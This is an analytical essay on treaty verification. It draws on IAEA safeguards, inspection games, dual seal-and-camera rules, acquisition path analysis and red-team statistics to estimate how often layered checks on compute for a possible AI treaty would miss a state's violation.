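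An inspector can counter a state's choice of where to cheat by choosing where to inspect at random and in secret. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector has one team for two sites, and that a violation goes undetected 10% of the time at the site with the team and 50% of the time at the other. If the state knows where the team will be, it cheats at the other site and escapes detection 50% of the time. If the inspector picks the site by a secret coin toss, the state escapes detection 30% of the time whichever site it uses. The figure to quote is therefore 30%, and calculating it requires no statistics on where states have cheated before.

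Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the general formula behind the earlier comparison of a state's gain from undetected cheating, G, with its loss if caught, L. Complying is better on average if

q < 1 / (1 + G/L)

With a joint miss probability of 5%, the state complies as long as the gain is less than 19 times the loss. With the table's average of 0.149%, the threshold would appear to be about 670 times the loss, so designing a treaty around the average would overstate deterrence by a factor of 35. The enrichment plant's 11.2% detection probability deters only if the loss is at least about eight times the gain. Krieger similarly defines effective IAEA safeguards as those under which the state's equilibrium strategy is to comply.

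False alarms complicate the game if they harm both sides and the inspector can choose not to verify. An inspector who was sure the state was complying would stop verifying to avoid false alarms, and a state that expected no verification would cheat. In the model's equilibrium, the state therefore cheats some of the time. Avenhaus's solution is *inspector leadership*, in which the inspector credibly announces that it will always verify and what false-alarm rate it will accept. If it sets that rate correctly, the state gains nothing by cheating and complies.

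Officials have often complained that these models assume a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best strategy without working out what would happen if it cheated.

Another of Avenhaus's examples, ticket checks on Munich's public transport, shows a more practical weakness. If inspectors check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, dodging the fare saves nothing on average. The real figures roughly met this condition, so the model predicts that fines will just cover the cost of the checks, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before being checked. A host state that issues the inspectors' visas and books their hotels could also recognise them before an inspection.

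The games also need a complete list of routes and a value for G/L, which would be hard to determine because it depends on a government's true estimate of its gain from a secret AI project. Most importantly, they take the miss probability on each route as given. Game theory removes the need to guess which route a violator will take, but someone still has to estimate that stolen keys would get past all three layers 5% of the time, and that estimate depends on how the layers fail together.

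### Forbidden computing across declared data centres

Data centres that a state has declared under an AI treaty are a little like strata. The treaty would need its own significant quantity, perhaps the computing required for one prohibited training run. In the following illustration, that amount is half the capacity of one data centre, and the state has 20 data centres of equal size. The Verifier estimates each centre's computing from its power draw with an error of 2% of capacity, and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the declared figure by more than 6%. (Real estimates would probably be much rougher.)

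If the state does all the work at one centre, the excess is 50% and detection is practically certain. If it spreads the work over ten centres, the excess is 5% at each, and all ten checks miss it 2.5% of the time. If it uses all 20 centres, the excess is 2.5% at each, and all 20 checks miss it 44% of the time.

These figures assume that errors are independent between sites. If a fifth of the error variance is shared because every site uses the same model of meter or the same analysis software, the figure for ten centres rises from 2.5% to 9.7%, as in the calibration table.

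The Verifier could respond by adding up the readings from all the sites. Burr describes a similar test that IAEA inspectors have for an overall trend in the differences between the operator's figures and their own. With independent errors and the same three-standard-deviation rule, the Verifier would detect the excess in the total for 20 centres 99.5% of the time. With a fifth of the error variance shared across sites, the detection rate would fall to about 33%.

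Splitting work among centres has much less effect on checks that re-run declared jobs. If 0.5% of all job records are false and the Verifier re-runs 500 jobs drawn at random from the combined records of the 20 centres, it has a 92% chance of picking at least one false record, however the state distributes them. As with the tap records, these checks miss work that never enters the records, though the heavy traffic that 20 centres would exchange while training one model might reveal it.

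## How the IAEA judges whether seals, cameras and other measures are independent

Sampling formulas depend on measurements, and inspectors can't keep measuring everything. Richter (2008) points out in *Containment and Surveillance* that plants now keep much of their nuclear material in heavily shielded pipes, or in thick-walled casks that nobody plans to open for regular stocktaking. The IAEA monitors such material with seals, cameras and sensors. These devices have no measured miss probability, so inspectors can't calculate how often two of them would miss the same removal and have to judge this from how the devices work.

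### What seals and cameras can establish

*Containment* means physical barriers, such as the walls of a storage pool or a cask, that keep people from reaching nuclear material unnoticed. *Surveillance* means observation by inspectors or recording devices. A seal joins the movable parts of a container, such as a cask and its lid, so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence.

IAEA (2022) describes two kinds of seal. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and unique markings. Active seals have a battery-powered circuit that checks a loop, such as an optical fibre, and records every opening in a cryptographically protected log. Radiation detectors can also run unattended, for example to count spent fuel bundles as they leave a reactor.

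These devices preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If inspectors measured the material in a cask last year, and neither the seal nor the camera has shown any sign of access since, that measurement still holds. An operator may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a sign of access does not prove that material is missing. Inspectors measure the material again to find out.

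Richter concludes that inspectors cannot determine a detection probability for a plant where they make only qualitative measurements or no measurements. In the late 1980s, a European working group took up how to rate the performance of seals and cameras, and it had reopened the question by the time Richter wrote.

### The condition for a dual system

The IAEA does have a rule for deciding when two devices count as more than one. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes three arrangements:

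- *single* containment and surveillance, in which at least one device covers each plausible diversion path
- duplication, in which a similar device backs up the first in case it breaks
- *dual* containment and surveillance, in which two devices cover each plausible path, are functionally independent, and are "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode"

Two different types of seal can qualify as dual, and so can seals combined with surveillance. A second camera of the same model would normally just duplicate the first, because a method that defeats one will probably defeat the other.

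The glossary's 2022 edition still mentions dual systems and their purpose, but it no longer defines them or includes the condition about tampering and failure. This doesn't show that the IAEA has relaxed its practice, because the glossary has no legal status and the agency removed terms from the new edition that it thought had no special meaning in safeguards. Anyone drafting a rule for another treaty would do better to copy the 2001 wording.

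Unlike the industrial checklists described earlier, the rule covers deliberate tampering as well as accidents. It also applies to each diversion path separately. Suppose inspectors put a passive and an active seal on the lid of a cask. A stolen cryptographic key might let a diverter forge the active seal's log, but it would be useless against the passive seal. If the diverter cut through the side of the cask and repaired it, both seals would stay intact. The pair is dual for the path through the lid but not for the path through the wall, where inspectors would need a camera or a close examination of the cask. Inspectors therefore have to check the container and the seal's attachment as well as the seal itself.

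The condition is a yes-or-no requirement and does not include a correlation or miss probability. Inspectors therefore judge independence from the design and from vulnerability assessments, in which specialists look for ways to defeat a device or alter its data. Outside laboratories often do these assessments. An Australian team, for example, assessed the digital module in the IAEA's standard camera. Smith and Deland, in *A design methodology for unattended monitoring systems*, make vulnerability analysis one of seven linked analyses. Others examine the threat, the possible scenarios and the system's performance. The designers revise the system until it meets criteria they set in advance.

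Testing each device separately isn't enough, because connecting two devices can create a shared failure. Richter describes systems that save storage by recording images only when a detector registers radiation, or when somebody attaches or removes an electronic seal. If someone diverting nuclear material shields the detector, the camera may also record nothing, even though the two devices have no parts in common. Richter recommends assessing the entire system, and the IAEA now requires engineers to validate the integration of components that have already passed individual tests.

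### What inspectors gain from a second device

A dual system gives the IAEA more confidence in the results, which lets inspectors re-verify the material less often. Because the agency normally uses dual systems where the material is difficult to verify, this can save inspectors considerable work.

Under the 2001 rules, a dual system gives an acceptable result only if both devices worked as specified, both support the operator's declarations, and neither shows evidence of tampering. This is the any-alarm rule from the three-layer example, and it has the usual drawback of more false alarms. For example, a power cut that darkens the camera's view can make the result unacceptable, and inspectors then have to follow up even if the seal is intact.

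Whether the trade is good depends on how often the second device misses removals that the first has missed. Suppose a seal misses 5% of removals and re-measuring the material would miss half of those, so that together they miss 2.5%. If inspectors replace the re-measurement with a camera that also misses 5% of removals, and the camera and seal are independent, the pair misses 0.25%. Even if they are not independent, the camera is the better choice as long as it misses less than half of the removals that got past the seal. In beta-factor terms, β could be almost 0.5 before the trade became bad.

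This is a fairly strong defence of judging independence by design. To make the decision, inspectors don't need to know whether β is 0.02 or 0.1, only that it is well below a half. A competent engineer who has examined both devices can probably tell that much. The danger is a path the engineer overlooked, such as the wall of the cask, where the second device might miss everything the first one misses. Re-measurement is the check most likely to expose such a mistake, so an inspectorate that stopped it entirely might never find out. The IAEA's rule is safer because it allows inspectors to re-verify less often but not to stop.

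### Combining monitors with inspections over time

Where devices do measure quantities, analysts can calculate a combined detection probability. Jarman and Smith (2016), in *Combining Inspection and Unattended Monitoring*, studied systems that would monitor all the declared material flowing through a plant. Inspectorates have traditionally relied on the operator's own measurements of this flow, so using their own equipment would remove one obvious shared cause of failure, a dishonest operator. Jarman and Smith calculated how the detection probabilities of continuous monitoring and ordinary sampling compare over time, using deliberately simple scenarios of material loss, and concluded that the two probabilities are rather easy to combine.

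The combined detection probability is easy to calculate if misses are independent, both between the monitor and the inspection and from one month's monitoring to the next. In an invented example, a plant loses a little material every month. The monitor has a 5% chance of detecting the loss each month, and an inspection at the end of the year has a 50% chance, independently of the monitor.

| Time since the losses began | Detected, if monthly results are independent | Detected, if every month repeats the first result |
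|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 5% |
| 6 months | 26% | 5% |
| 12 months, before the inspection | 46% | 5% |
| 12 months, after the inspection | 73% | 52.5% |

If the monitor has a constant calibration error, like the shared error in the sampling examples, the first result could recur every month. If the inspectors also calibrated their own instruments against the same faulty standard, even the 52.5% would be too high.

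*Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems* (Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin, 2012) takes a similar approach to combining nuclear material accounting with process monitoring. It judges the combined system by its probability of raising an alarm given a particular diversion scenario. Fixing the scenario, including the size of the theft, removes one source of dependence, much as fixing the state's level of effort did in the hidden-state model. Another source remains. Plants often use process readings to estimate how much material is inside the equipment, and that estimate goes into the accounts, so one false reading can distort the results of both subsystems.

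### Following the routes to a weapon

A state that steals material from a cask must still turn it into a usable form to make a weapon, and each further step gives inspectors another chance to notice. *Acquisition path analysis* is the study of the routes by which a state could obtain weapons-usable nuclear material.

IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives an example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path has four steps:

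1. The state diverts uranium from the conversion plant.
2. An undeclared workshop makes the uranium into targets.
3. The declared reactor secretly irradiates the targets, which produces plutonium in them.
4. An undeclared plant separates the plutonium.

The IAEA sets a technical objective for detecting each step and prioritises the objectives based on factors such as the state's technical abilities and the number of paths that include the step. It analyses what a state could do without judging its intentions.

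Listner, Canty and colleagues turn this analysis into a calculation in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, a paper for a 2014 IAEA symposium. They draw a network in which each point is a form of nuclear material and each link is a process that changes one form into another. A link can be diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, undeclared import or processing in a hidden facility. Experts grade each link from 0 to 3 for difficulty, time and cost, and the average of these grades is the link's length. Software then finds every path to weapons-usable material and ranks them by total length, treating the shortest as the most attractive.

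Each link also has a miss probability for every measure that might detect it. To get the miss probability for a whole path, Listner and colleagues multiply all of these together:

path miss probability = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

In an example with invented figures for the four-step path, inspectors miss each of the two steps at declared facilities 50% of the time and each of the two hidden steps 80% of the time. They miss all four steps 16% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), so they detect the state on this path 84% of the time.

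Independence may be a reasonable assumption for the declared steps, because they happen at different sites where inspectors use different instruments. It is harder to defend for the hidden steps, because inspectors would look for both the workshop and the separation plant with much the same satellite images, open publications and tips from other governments. If missing one hidden step always meant missing the other, the path miss probability would be 20% instead of 16%.

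That difference is small because the declared steps account for most of the detection probability. On a path with three hidden steps and no declared ones, the product rule gives a miss probability of 51%. If the inspectors' sources always miss the three steps together, it is 80%, and detection falls from 49% to 20%. The product rule is therefore least reliable for paths with only hidden steps, which a careful violator would prefer.

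Listner and colleagues then treat the choice of path as a game. The state's gain from success is largest on the shortest path and is inversely proportional to path length. If false alarms are ignored, the condition for compliance is the same as in Avenhaus's inspection games. When the gain from the shortest path equals the loss if caught, the state will still comply if inspectors miss that path up to 50% of the time. On a path twice as long, the gain is half as large and the limit rises to 67%. An inspectorate can use this to divide its budget, since a difficult path needs less monitoring than an easy one. The model produces a single effectiveness score, but this is derived from the inspectorate's expected payoff in the game and is not a detection probability.

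### Four ways to find a number for a hidden facility

Listner and colleagues take the miss probabilities for declared facilities from existing sampling models. No such model exists for hidden facilities, which could be anywhere in a country, or for undeclared imports, evidence of which could be anywhere in the world. They propose four methods for these two cases.

| Method | Source of the number | Main difficulty |
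|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Assume the same 10% miss probability as declared facilities when all measures are in place | Hardly anyone could check it |
| Bayesian | Combine the probability of each sign of a hidden activity with a prior probability that the activity exists | Nobody knows the prior |
| Frequentist | Count past violations that inspectors detected and missed | Very few cases |
| Process | Estimate the error in each stage of the inspectorate's intelligence work | Somebody still has to estimate the errors |

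The analogy method makes an odd assumption about dependence. If the inspectorate applies only half of its measures, the method halves the detection probability from 90% to 45%, so each half misses 55% of violations. If the two halves were independent, together they would miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. The method instead assumes that they miss 10%, the lowest joint miss probability possible (0.55 + 0.55 − 1). It therefore assumes that the violations missed by each half overlap as little as possible, while the path formula assumes that the halves are independent.

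The Bayesian method starts from the IAEA's technical description of the nuclear fuel cycle, which lists the signs that each activity tends to produce. An analyst updates the probability of a hidden plant as signs appear and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. Simulating this many times gives the probability of missing a hidden plant. Using the same prior for every state would be fair but hardly realistic, as Listner and colleagues admit. The analyst would also have to know how often several signs appear together, because a state that hides one will probably try to hide the rest.

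A miss probability estimated from past cases is probably too low, because violations that nobody discovers aren't counted. If inspectors had detected eight violations and two others had come to light later, the estimate would be 2 out of 10, or 20%. If five more had stayed secret, the true figure would be 7 out of 15, or 47%.

The process method divides intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and reporting. An error at any stage can cause a case to be missed, so if each stage independently has a 10% chance of error, the total miss probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Dependence between stages would lower this figure, to 10% if the same cases went wrong at every stage. Dependence between verification layers raises the miss probability, because a case is missed only if every layer misses it. An analyst who assumes independence throughout will therefore overestimate the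 chance that one layer misses a case and underestimate the chance that all the layers miss it.

### Why the IAEA does not combine everything into one number

The IAEA uses acquisition paths but does not multiply probabilities along them. Under its *state-level concept*, it considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole rather than facility by facility. It still plans inspections of declared facilities with target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities, its 2014 document states only that the agency will specify the level of effort "in more general terms".

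A team for each state assesses whether all the available information is consistent, including the state's declarations, inspection results, open publications and material from other governments. The IAEA draws a conclusion about the state each year, after it has finished the necessary activities, followed up any anomalies and found nothing it considers a safeguards concern. It describes the result as credible assurance and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. It doesn't attach a combined detection probability to the conclusion.

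A good reason to review all the sources together is that the team can notice contradictions between them. A state's declared imports may look normal until they are compared with another country's reported exports to that state, and neither report would raise an alarm alone. The formula for combined detection multiplies miss probabilities, which assumes that each source either raises an alarm by itself or contributes nothing. It would therefore underestimate what the inspectors can do in such cases.

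The IAEA's experience with fixed rules also supports relying on judgement. Its older Safeguards Criteria listed the activities inspectors were to carry out but not their objectives, and the agency found that inspectors concentrated on completing the list. The safeguards system also failed to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme before the early 1990s, despite high detection probabilities at declared sites.

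Evaluating everything together has its own common-cause problem. The team that interprets the evidence about a state also designs the inspection plan. If it wrongly believes the state has no interest in reprocessing, it may collect less evidence about reprocessing and explain away what it does collect. The IAEA tries to limit this with structured methods, teams of specialists, a departmental committee and a separate quality review. These should help, but the reviewers start from the team's report.

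Listner and colleagues object that an inspectorate has to divide its budget between declared and hidden activities, and can hardly justify the division if it has numbers for only one of them. They also want a method that outsiders can reproduce. After several governments also raised questions about the concept in 2013, the IAEA held six technical meetings and promised to treat states with the same type of agreement consistently.

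Other critics doubt the numbers the IAEA does have. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a 2005 conference paper, Thomas Cochran compared the agency's detection goals with its own estimates of how fast a state could make weapon components. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, the estimate was 7 to 10 days, but the goal was to detect a diversion within a month. Cochran added that limited money and resistance from member states made inspections less frequent than the goals implied. The 2014 document has the same one-month goal.

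Cochran also questioned whether inspectors could detect diversion at plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. A pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium. Its accounts are typically off by 0.5–1%, or 4–8 kg, and a significant quantity is 8 kg. Cochran estimated that at a plant ten times the size, a state could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection. Richter, who is much more sympathetic to the system, also thinks a detection probability means little at very large plants.

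A 90% target describes what the inspectors planned and is not evidence that they would catch nine diversions in ten. The agency's technical advisers offered the goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. Its defenders can reasonably point this out, and can add that unattended equipment covers some of the time between visits. By the end of 2013 the IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities.

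### What an AI inspectorate could copy

The condition for a dual system would transfer easily to an AI treaty. The table applies the 2001 wording to three pairs of devices. The answers are illustrative judgements that a vulnerability assessment would have to confirm.

| Path to guard | Pair of devices | Does the pair qualify as dual? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training on declared chips | Chip attestation and network taps, with one trusted cluster analysing both | No, because corrupted analysis software would defeat both |
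| Undeclared training on declared chips | Chip attestation and power sensors, from different suppliers and with separate analysis | Possibly, if the assessors find no shared keys or parts |
| Adding an untapped cable | Passive seals on cable cabinets, and cameras | Probably, if no cable can leave by a route that neither covers |

A pair of measures that qualified could justify fewer inspections, as it does at the IAEA, without anyone having to agree on a value for β. Negotiators might find this much easier to accept than a disputed probability.

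Path analysis would also work for an AI treaty. A state might declare working chips broken, move them to a hidden building, connect the power and train a prohibited model. Inspectors could set an objective for each step, such as checking the serial numbers of discarded chips or looking for unexplained electricity use. They would also learn which steps they would detect from the same evidence. If satellite images are the main way of finding both the building and its power supply, those two steps give inspectors little more than one chance of detection.

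When a seal breaks, IAEA inspectors can measure the material to find out whether any is missing. This fallback would be much harder to reproduce for AI. An AI inspectorate can recount chips, but it can't count the calculations they performed during a gap in the camera record. Re-running declared work helps only with work that somebody recorded. An alarm could therefore stay unresolved permanently, so an AI inspectorate has reason to be more reluctant than the IAEA to reduce inspections in exchange for a second device.

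Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant with cloth, and the particles they collect can reveal past activities that the operator never declared. The IAEA can therefore sometimes discover years later that its seals and cameras missed something, and learn which of its judgements about independence were wrong. A chip whose memory the operator has erased probably carries no comparable record of the model it trained, so an AI inspectorate would have far fewer chances to learn this from real violations.

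## Learning dependence from joint red-team exercises

An AI inspectorate may rarely be able to learn from real violations, but it can learn from staged ones. In a red-team exercise, specialists try to break the rules without being detected, and the organisers know afterwards exactly what they did. If every attempted violation is tested against both of two verification layers, the results can show how often both layers miss the same attempt. The trial results in the worked examples below are invented.

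### Testing the same violation against every layer

Suppose one team makes 40 attempts to get past chip attestation, and another makes 40 unrelated attempts to get past network taps. Each team succeeds four times. Each layer then appears to miss 10% of violations, but the results are consistent with any probability from zero to 10% that both layers miss the same violation. A thousand more attempts of this kind would make the two 10% estimates more precise but would not show how often the misses coincide.

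A joint trial also has to continue after the first alarm. In a real inspection, an attestation alarm would bring in investigators, and nobody would learn whether the taps would have caught the violation too. The people watching each layer should therefore not hear about the other layer's alarms until the attempt is over.

Organisers could save money by replaying a recorded attempt against one layer at a time. This works as long as the layers don't affect each other. It would miss a weakness that appears only when engineers connect the layers, as with the safeguards cameras that record only when a radiation detector triggers them.

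A joint campaign of 40 attempts might turn out like this:

| | Taps detect | Taps miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation detects | 33 | 2 |
| Attestation misses | 3 | 2 |

Attestation missed five of the 40 attempts and the taps missed four. If the layers were independent, we would expect about half an attempt to escape both (40 × 5/40 × 4/40), but two did. This suggests dependence but doesn't establish it, because independent layers with these totals would produce two or more joint misses about 7% of the time.

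### Adding the results to a prior

Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed before the trial, and uses results like these to update it. The updated distribution is the *posterior*.

The unknowns are the probabilities of the four outcomes, which must add up to 100%. The *Dirichlet distribution* suits this problem because it has one weight for each outcome, which the analyst can treat as a count of imaginary earlier attempts. To update the distribution, the analyst only has to add the real counts to the weights. The average probability of an outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

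In the next table, the analyst starts with ten imaginary attempts, divided as independence predicts for two layers that each miss 10%.

| Outcome | Prior weight | Observed | Posterior weight | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 8.1 | 33 | 41.1 | 82.2% |
| Only attestation misses | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 7.8% |
| Only taps miss | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.8% |
| Both miss | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 4.2% |
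| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100% |

The campaign raises the mean estimate of the joint miss probability from 1% to 4.2%, so the estimated combined detection probability falls from 99% to 95.8%. The uncertainty is still large, with a 95% credible interval of about 0.6% to 11% for the joint miss probability.

An analyst with no prior opinion might give each outcome a weight of one, which yields an average of 6.8%. But that prior assumes that a quarter of all violations escape both layers, and few people would agree to install equipment they expected to perform that badly.

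Larger campaigns reduce the uncertainty slowly. Suppose the organisers know that each layer misses 10% of violations, and want an 80% chance of showing that the layers are not independent at the usual 5% significance level. If 3.25% of violations escape both layers, as in the hidden-state example, they need about 250 attempts. If β is 0.1, so that 1.8% escape both, they need well over a thousand.

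### Starting from the nuclear records

The alpha-factor model provides a prior based on real failures. For two layers, α2 is the fraction of failure events in which one shared cause defeats both. Only trials with at least one miss count as failure events, so the 33 attempts that both layers detected would provide no information about α2.

The 1998 nuclear guide's generic prior for two components is Beta(0.47, 9.53). A beta distribution is a Dirichlet distribution with two outcomes, so this prior has a weight of 0.47 for shared failures and 9.53 for single failures. Its mean is 0.47/10, or 0.047.

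The prior carries only as much weight as ten events, although it draws on 16 years of plant records. Ma and colleagues explain that the guide's method keeps the average from the records but otherwise makes the distribution as uncertain as possible. This is useful for AI layers, because a few dozen trials can outweigh a prior that may not suit them. Ma and colleagues also note that the choice of prior is critical in this kind of estimate.

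Suppose ten trials produce at least one miss each, and a shared cause defeats both layers in three of them. The new mean is

(0.47 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 0.17

If no shared cause appears in any of the ten, it is

0.47 / (10 + 10) = 0.024

The next table compares these results with those from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of α2 from zero to one as equally likely. The table converts each mean to β with the non-staggered formula because both layers face every attempt. The last column assumes that each layer misses 10% of violations.

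| Prior | Shared-cause misses in ten trials | Mean α2 | β | Violations that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 generic | 3 | 0.17 | 30% | 3.5% |
| 1998 generic | 0 | 0.024 | 5% | 1.4% |
| Uniform | 3 | 0.33 | 50% | 5.3% |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.083 | 15% | 2.3% |

After ten trials without a shared-cause miss, the estimates from the two priors still differ by a factor of more than three. A negotiator who wanted a reassuring estimate could get one largely by choosing the more favorable prior.

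With the generic prior, the mean falls below 0.01 when 0.47/(10 + n) < 0.01, which takes more than 37 trials with a miss and no shared-cause failure. If each layer misses 10% of violations, roughly 19% of attempts produce a miss, so the red team would need about 195 attempts. With the uniform prior, it would need more than 98 such trials, or about 516 attempts.

A mean of 0.01 also does not rule out higher values of α2. After 37 trials without a shared-cause miss, there is still a one-in-twenty chance under the generic prior that α2 is above about 0.04.

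The organisers could get more misses per attempt by making the attempts harder to detect. If each layer missed 40% of them, at least one layer would miss 64% of attempts, and about 58 attempts would be enough to get 37 with a miss. But α2 may differ between hard and ordinary attempts, and more of the joint misses would be coincidences.

### Joint misses that happen by chance

Two independent layers sometimes miss the same violation by chance. If each misses in 10% of trials, both miss in 1% and at least one misses in 19%. Both therefore miss in 0.01/0.19, or 5.3%, of the trials where at least one does, even though their failures have no shared cause.

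That figure happens to be close to the generic prior's 0.047, so an analyst could easily mistake it for confirmation of the nuclear value. Treating it as α2 gives a β of 10% and a joint miss probability of 1.8%. The true values are zero and 1%, and further testing would not correct the error.

Nuclear analysts rarely have to worry about this. If two independent diesel generators each fail to start once in 450 demands, both will fail in only about 0.1% of the trials in which at least one fails. If two independent verification layers each miss half of all violations, both will miss 33% of the violations that at least one misses.

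One remedy is to find the cause of each joint miss. In the ten-trial example, suppose investigators conclude that all three joint misses were coincidences. They should then count each one as two single failures, which brings the number of single failures to 13. Reclassifying these three events lowers the mean of α2 from 0.17 to 0.47/23, or 0.020, a factor of more than eight.

In doubtful cases, the investigators can split an event between the two categories, as nuclear analysts do. Red-team exercises have an advantage here over accident reports, because the people who caused the failure can explain how they did it.

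Some joint misses are hard to classify as either a shared cause or a coincidence. If the red team hid its work unusually well, each layer may have missed it for its own technical reason, even though both would have caught an ordinary attempt. Analysts don't have to classify such cases, because they can estimate the joint miss probability directly from the four-outcome table.

However, the table's result depends on which attempts the organisers include. Suppose half the attempts are easy to detect and each layer misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard to detect and each layer misses 18%. Within each half, the layers are independent. Across all attempts, each layer misses 10%, but 1.64% escape both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.07. That correlation would come entirely from the organisers' mix of easy and hard attempts. Publishing a separate table for each level of difficulty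 would show this.

### Repeated methods, weaker teams and repairs

The calculations so far treat every attempt as independent evidence, but red teams usually try variations on a method once they find a promising one.

Suppose the red team used the same stolen key in all three shared-cause misses in the ten-trial example. An analyst might reasonably count them as one event, leaving seven single failures and one shared failure. The mean of α2 is then 1.47/18, or 0.08, which is less than half the original estimate. Repetition can also make layers look more independent than they are. If thirty-seven single misses all came from variations on five methods, they might provide little more evidence than five trials, and the mean of α2 would then be about 0.03 instead of 0.01.

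Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If n attempts consist of groups of m similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the campaign is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent attempts. Forty attempts made up of eight methods with five variations each, and an r of 0.5, are worth about 13. The organisers would do better to ask several teams with different backgrounds for a few attempts each, even if this costs more than asking one team for 40.

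A red team will also usually have less money, time and secret knowledge than a state. If it gets past both layers, a state probably can too, but its failure is only weak evidence that a state would fail. An analyst could allow for this by giving less weight to trials without a shared-cause miss, but would have to judge how much less. At a quarter weight, 37 such trials would leave α2 at about 0.024, and getting it below 0.01 would take about 780 attempts.

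It helps to give the red team advantages that a state might obtain by espionage, such as the full design documents or an accomplice on the inspection staff. The resulting estimate is the probability of detecting a state that already has those advantages, which suits a strategic violator better than an average over causes of failure. But the organizers can't give the team an advantage that would come only from a discovery they don't know about.

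Engineers should fix any shared flaw that a trial exposes, but the trial's result then applies only to the system as it was before the repair. Suppose they repair the flaws behind the three shared-cause misses, and ten new trials with at least one miss reveal no more shared-cause misses.

| Treatment of the first round | Mean α2 after the second round |
|---|---|
| Count it fully | 0.12 |
| Give it half weight | 0.08 |
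| Ignore it | 0.024 |

Giving the first round half weight is a reasonable compromise but has no deeper justification. Ignoring the round would assume that the repairs worked and that the designers made no other mistakes of the same kind, while counting it fully would assume that the repairs achieved nothing. The nuclear analysts made a similar choice when they dropped the early years from their data.

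The organisers can reduce the guesswork by repeating the successful attempts after the repair, then bringing in new teams that have not seen the earlier results. If each new team finds another shared flaw, the old results are still relevant even though engineers have fixed every flaw they revealed.

### What the 1988 nuclear tests compared

Governments have run large verification exercises, but mostly for reasons other than measuring dependence. In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each observed a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Amodo cites the experiment as an example of the cooperation that AI verification needs.

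A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how to measure the size of the tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes the American method, CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives an estimate of the explosion's size. Seismic stations estimate the size from waves that have travelled through the earth, sometimes for thousands of kilometres.

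At the American test, CORRTEX put the yield at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons, which according to Soviet reports was the planned size. American officials also insisted that the test was within the limit. If they were right, the United States would have been wrongly accused under a rule that treated any alarm as a violation, but cleared under one that required both methods to agree.

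Measuring the same explosion with both methods was the right design for studying dependence. But neither side was trying to hide anything, and the experiment compared estimates of size instead of recording detections and misses. One pair of readings also can't establish a correlation.

The Soviet test could have provided another pair. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated its yield at 118 kilotons, using four stations within 750 km and a formula based on Nevada tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to release the yield, even though the Soviet Union had given permission. Outside researchers therefore couldn't check the seismic estimate against it. An AI treaty body should agree on what it will publish before its trials begin.

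A wrong assumption about the rock can also cause errors in both methods, because CORRTEX and seismic stations both estimate an explosion's size from how the surrounding ground moves. In 1965 the seismic formula used for Nevada gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, because the rock there carried the waves more efficiently.

Van der Vink and Paine calculate how much several seismic measurements can improve on one. If each method is accurate to within a factor of K, then Z methods with independent random errors are together accurate to within a factor of

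K^(1/√Z)

Three independent methods, each with a K of 2, would therefore together be accurate to within a factor of 1.5. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative value), the factor would be 1.6, about the same as for two independent methods. Van der Vink and Paine consider the random errors of three types of seismic wave to be independent for any one explosion. Errors from the geology of a test site are systematic, and removing them requires explosions of known size at that site.

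### The test-ban inspection in Jordan

The largest field exercise took place in Jordan in November and December 2014, when the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) tested whether its inspectors could locate the site of a secret underground explosion. Mackby (2015), who attended as a technical observer, describes how the exercise worked in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*

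Experts from seven countries wrote a scenario about a fictional state, Maridia, and a neighbour that suspected it of a nuclear test. Only the control team knew the scenario in advance. The designers set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before analysis. Forty inspectors then searched a 1,000-square-kilometre area with 15 of the 17 techniques in the treaty. Actors on the Maridian side offered innocent explanations, delayed equipment and closed part of a site to inspectors.

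The inspectors began with flights, photographs and seismic sensors, and marked 29 areas of interest. They narrowed these to two, and in one of them found gases that strongly suggested a nuclear explosion. The CTBTO's executive secretary said the exercise had shown it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us" (CTBTO, *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*).

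One success in one scenario can't support that claim. With a uniform prior, it gives a mean detection probability of two-thirds and 95% confidence only that the true value is above 22%. The head of the evaluation team was more careful, calling the exercise successful "on its own terms", according to Inter Press Service.

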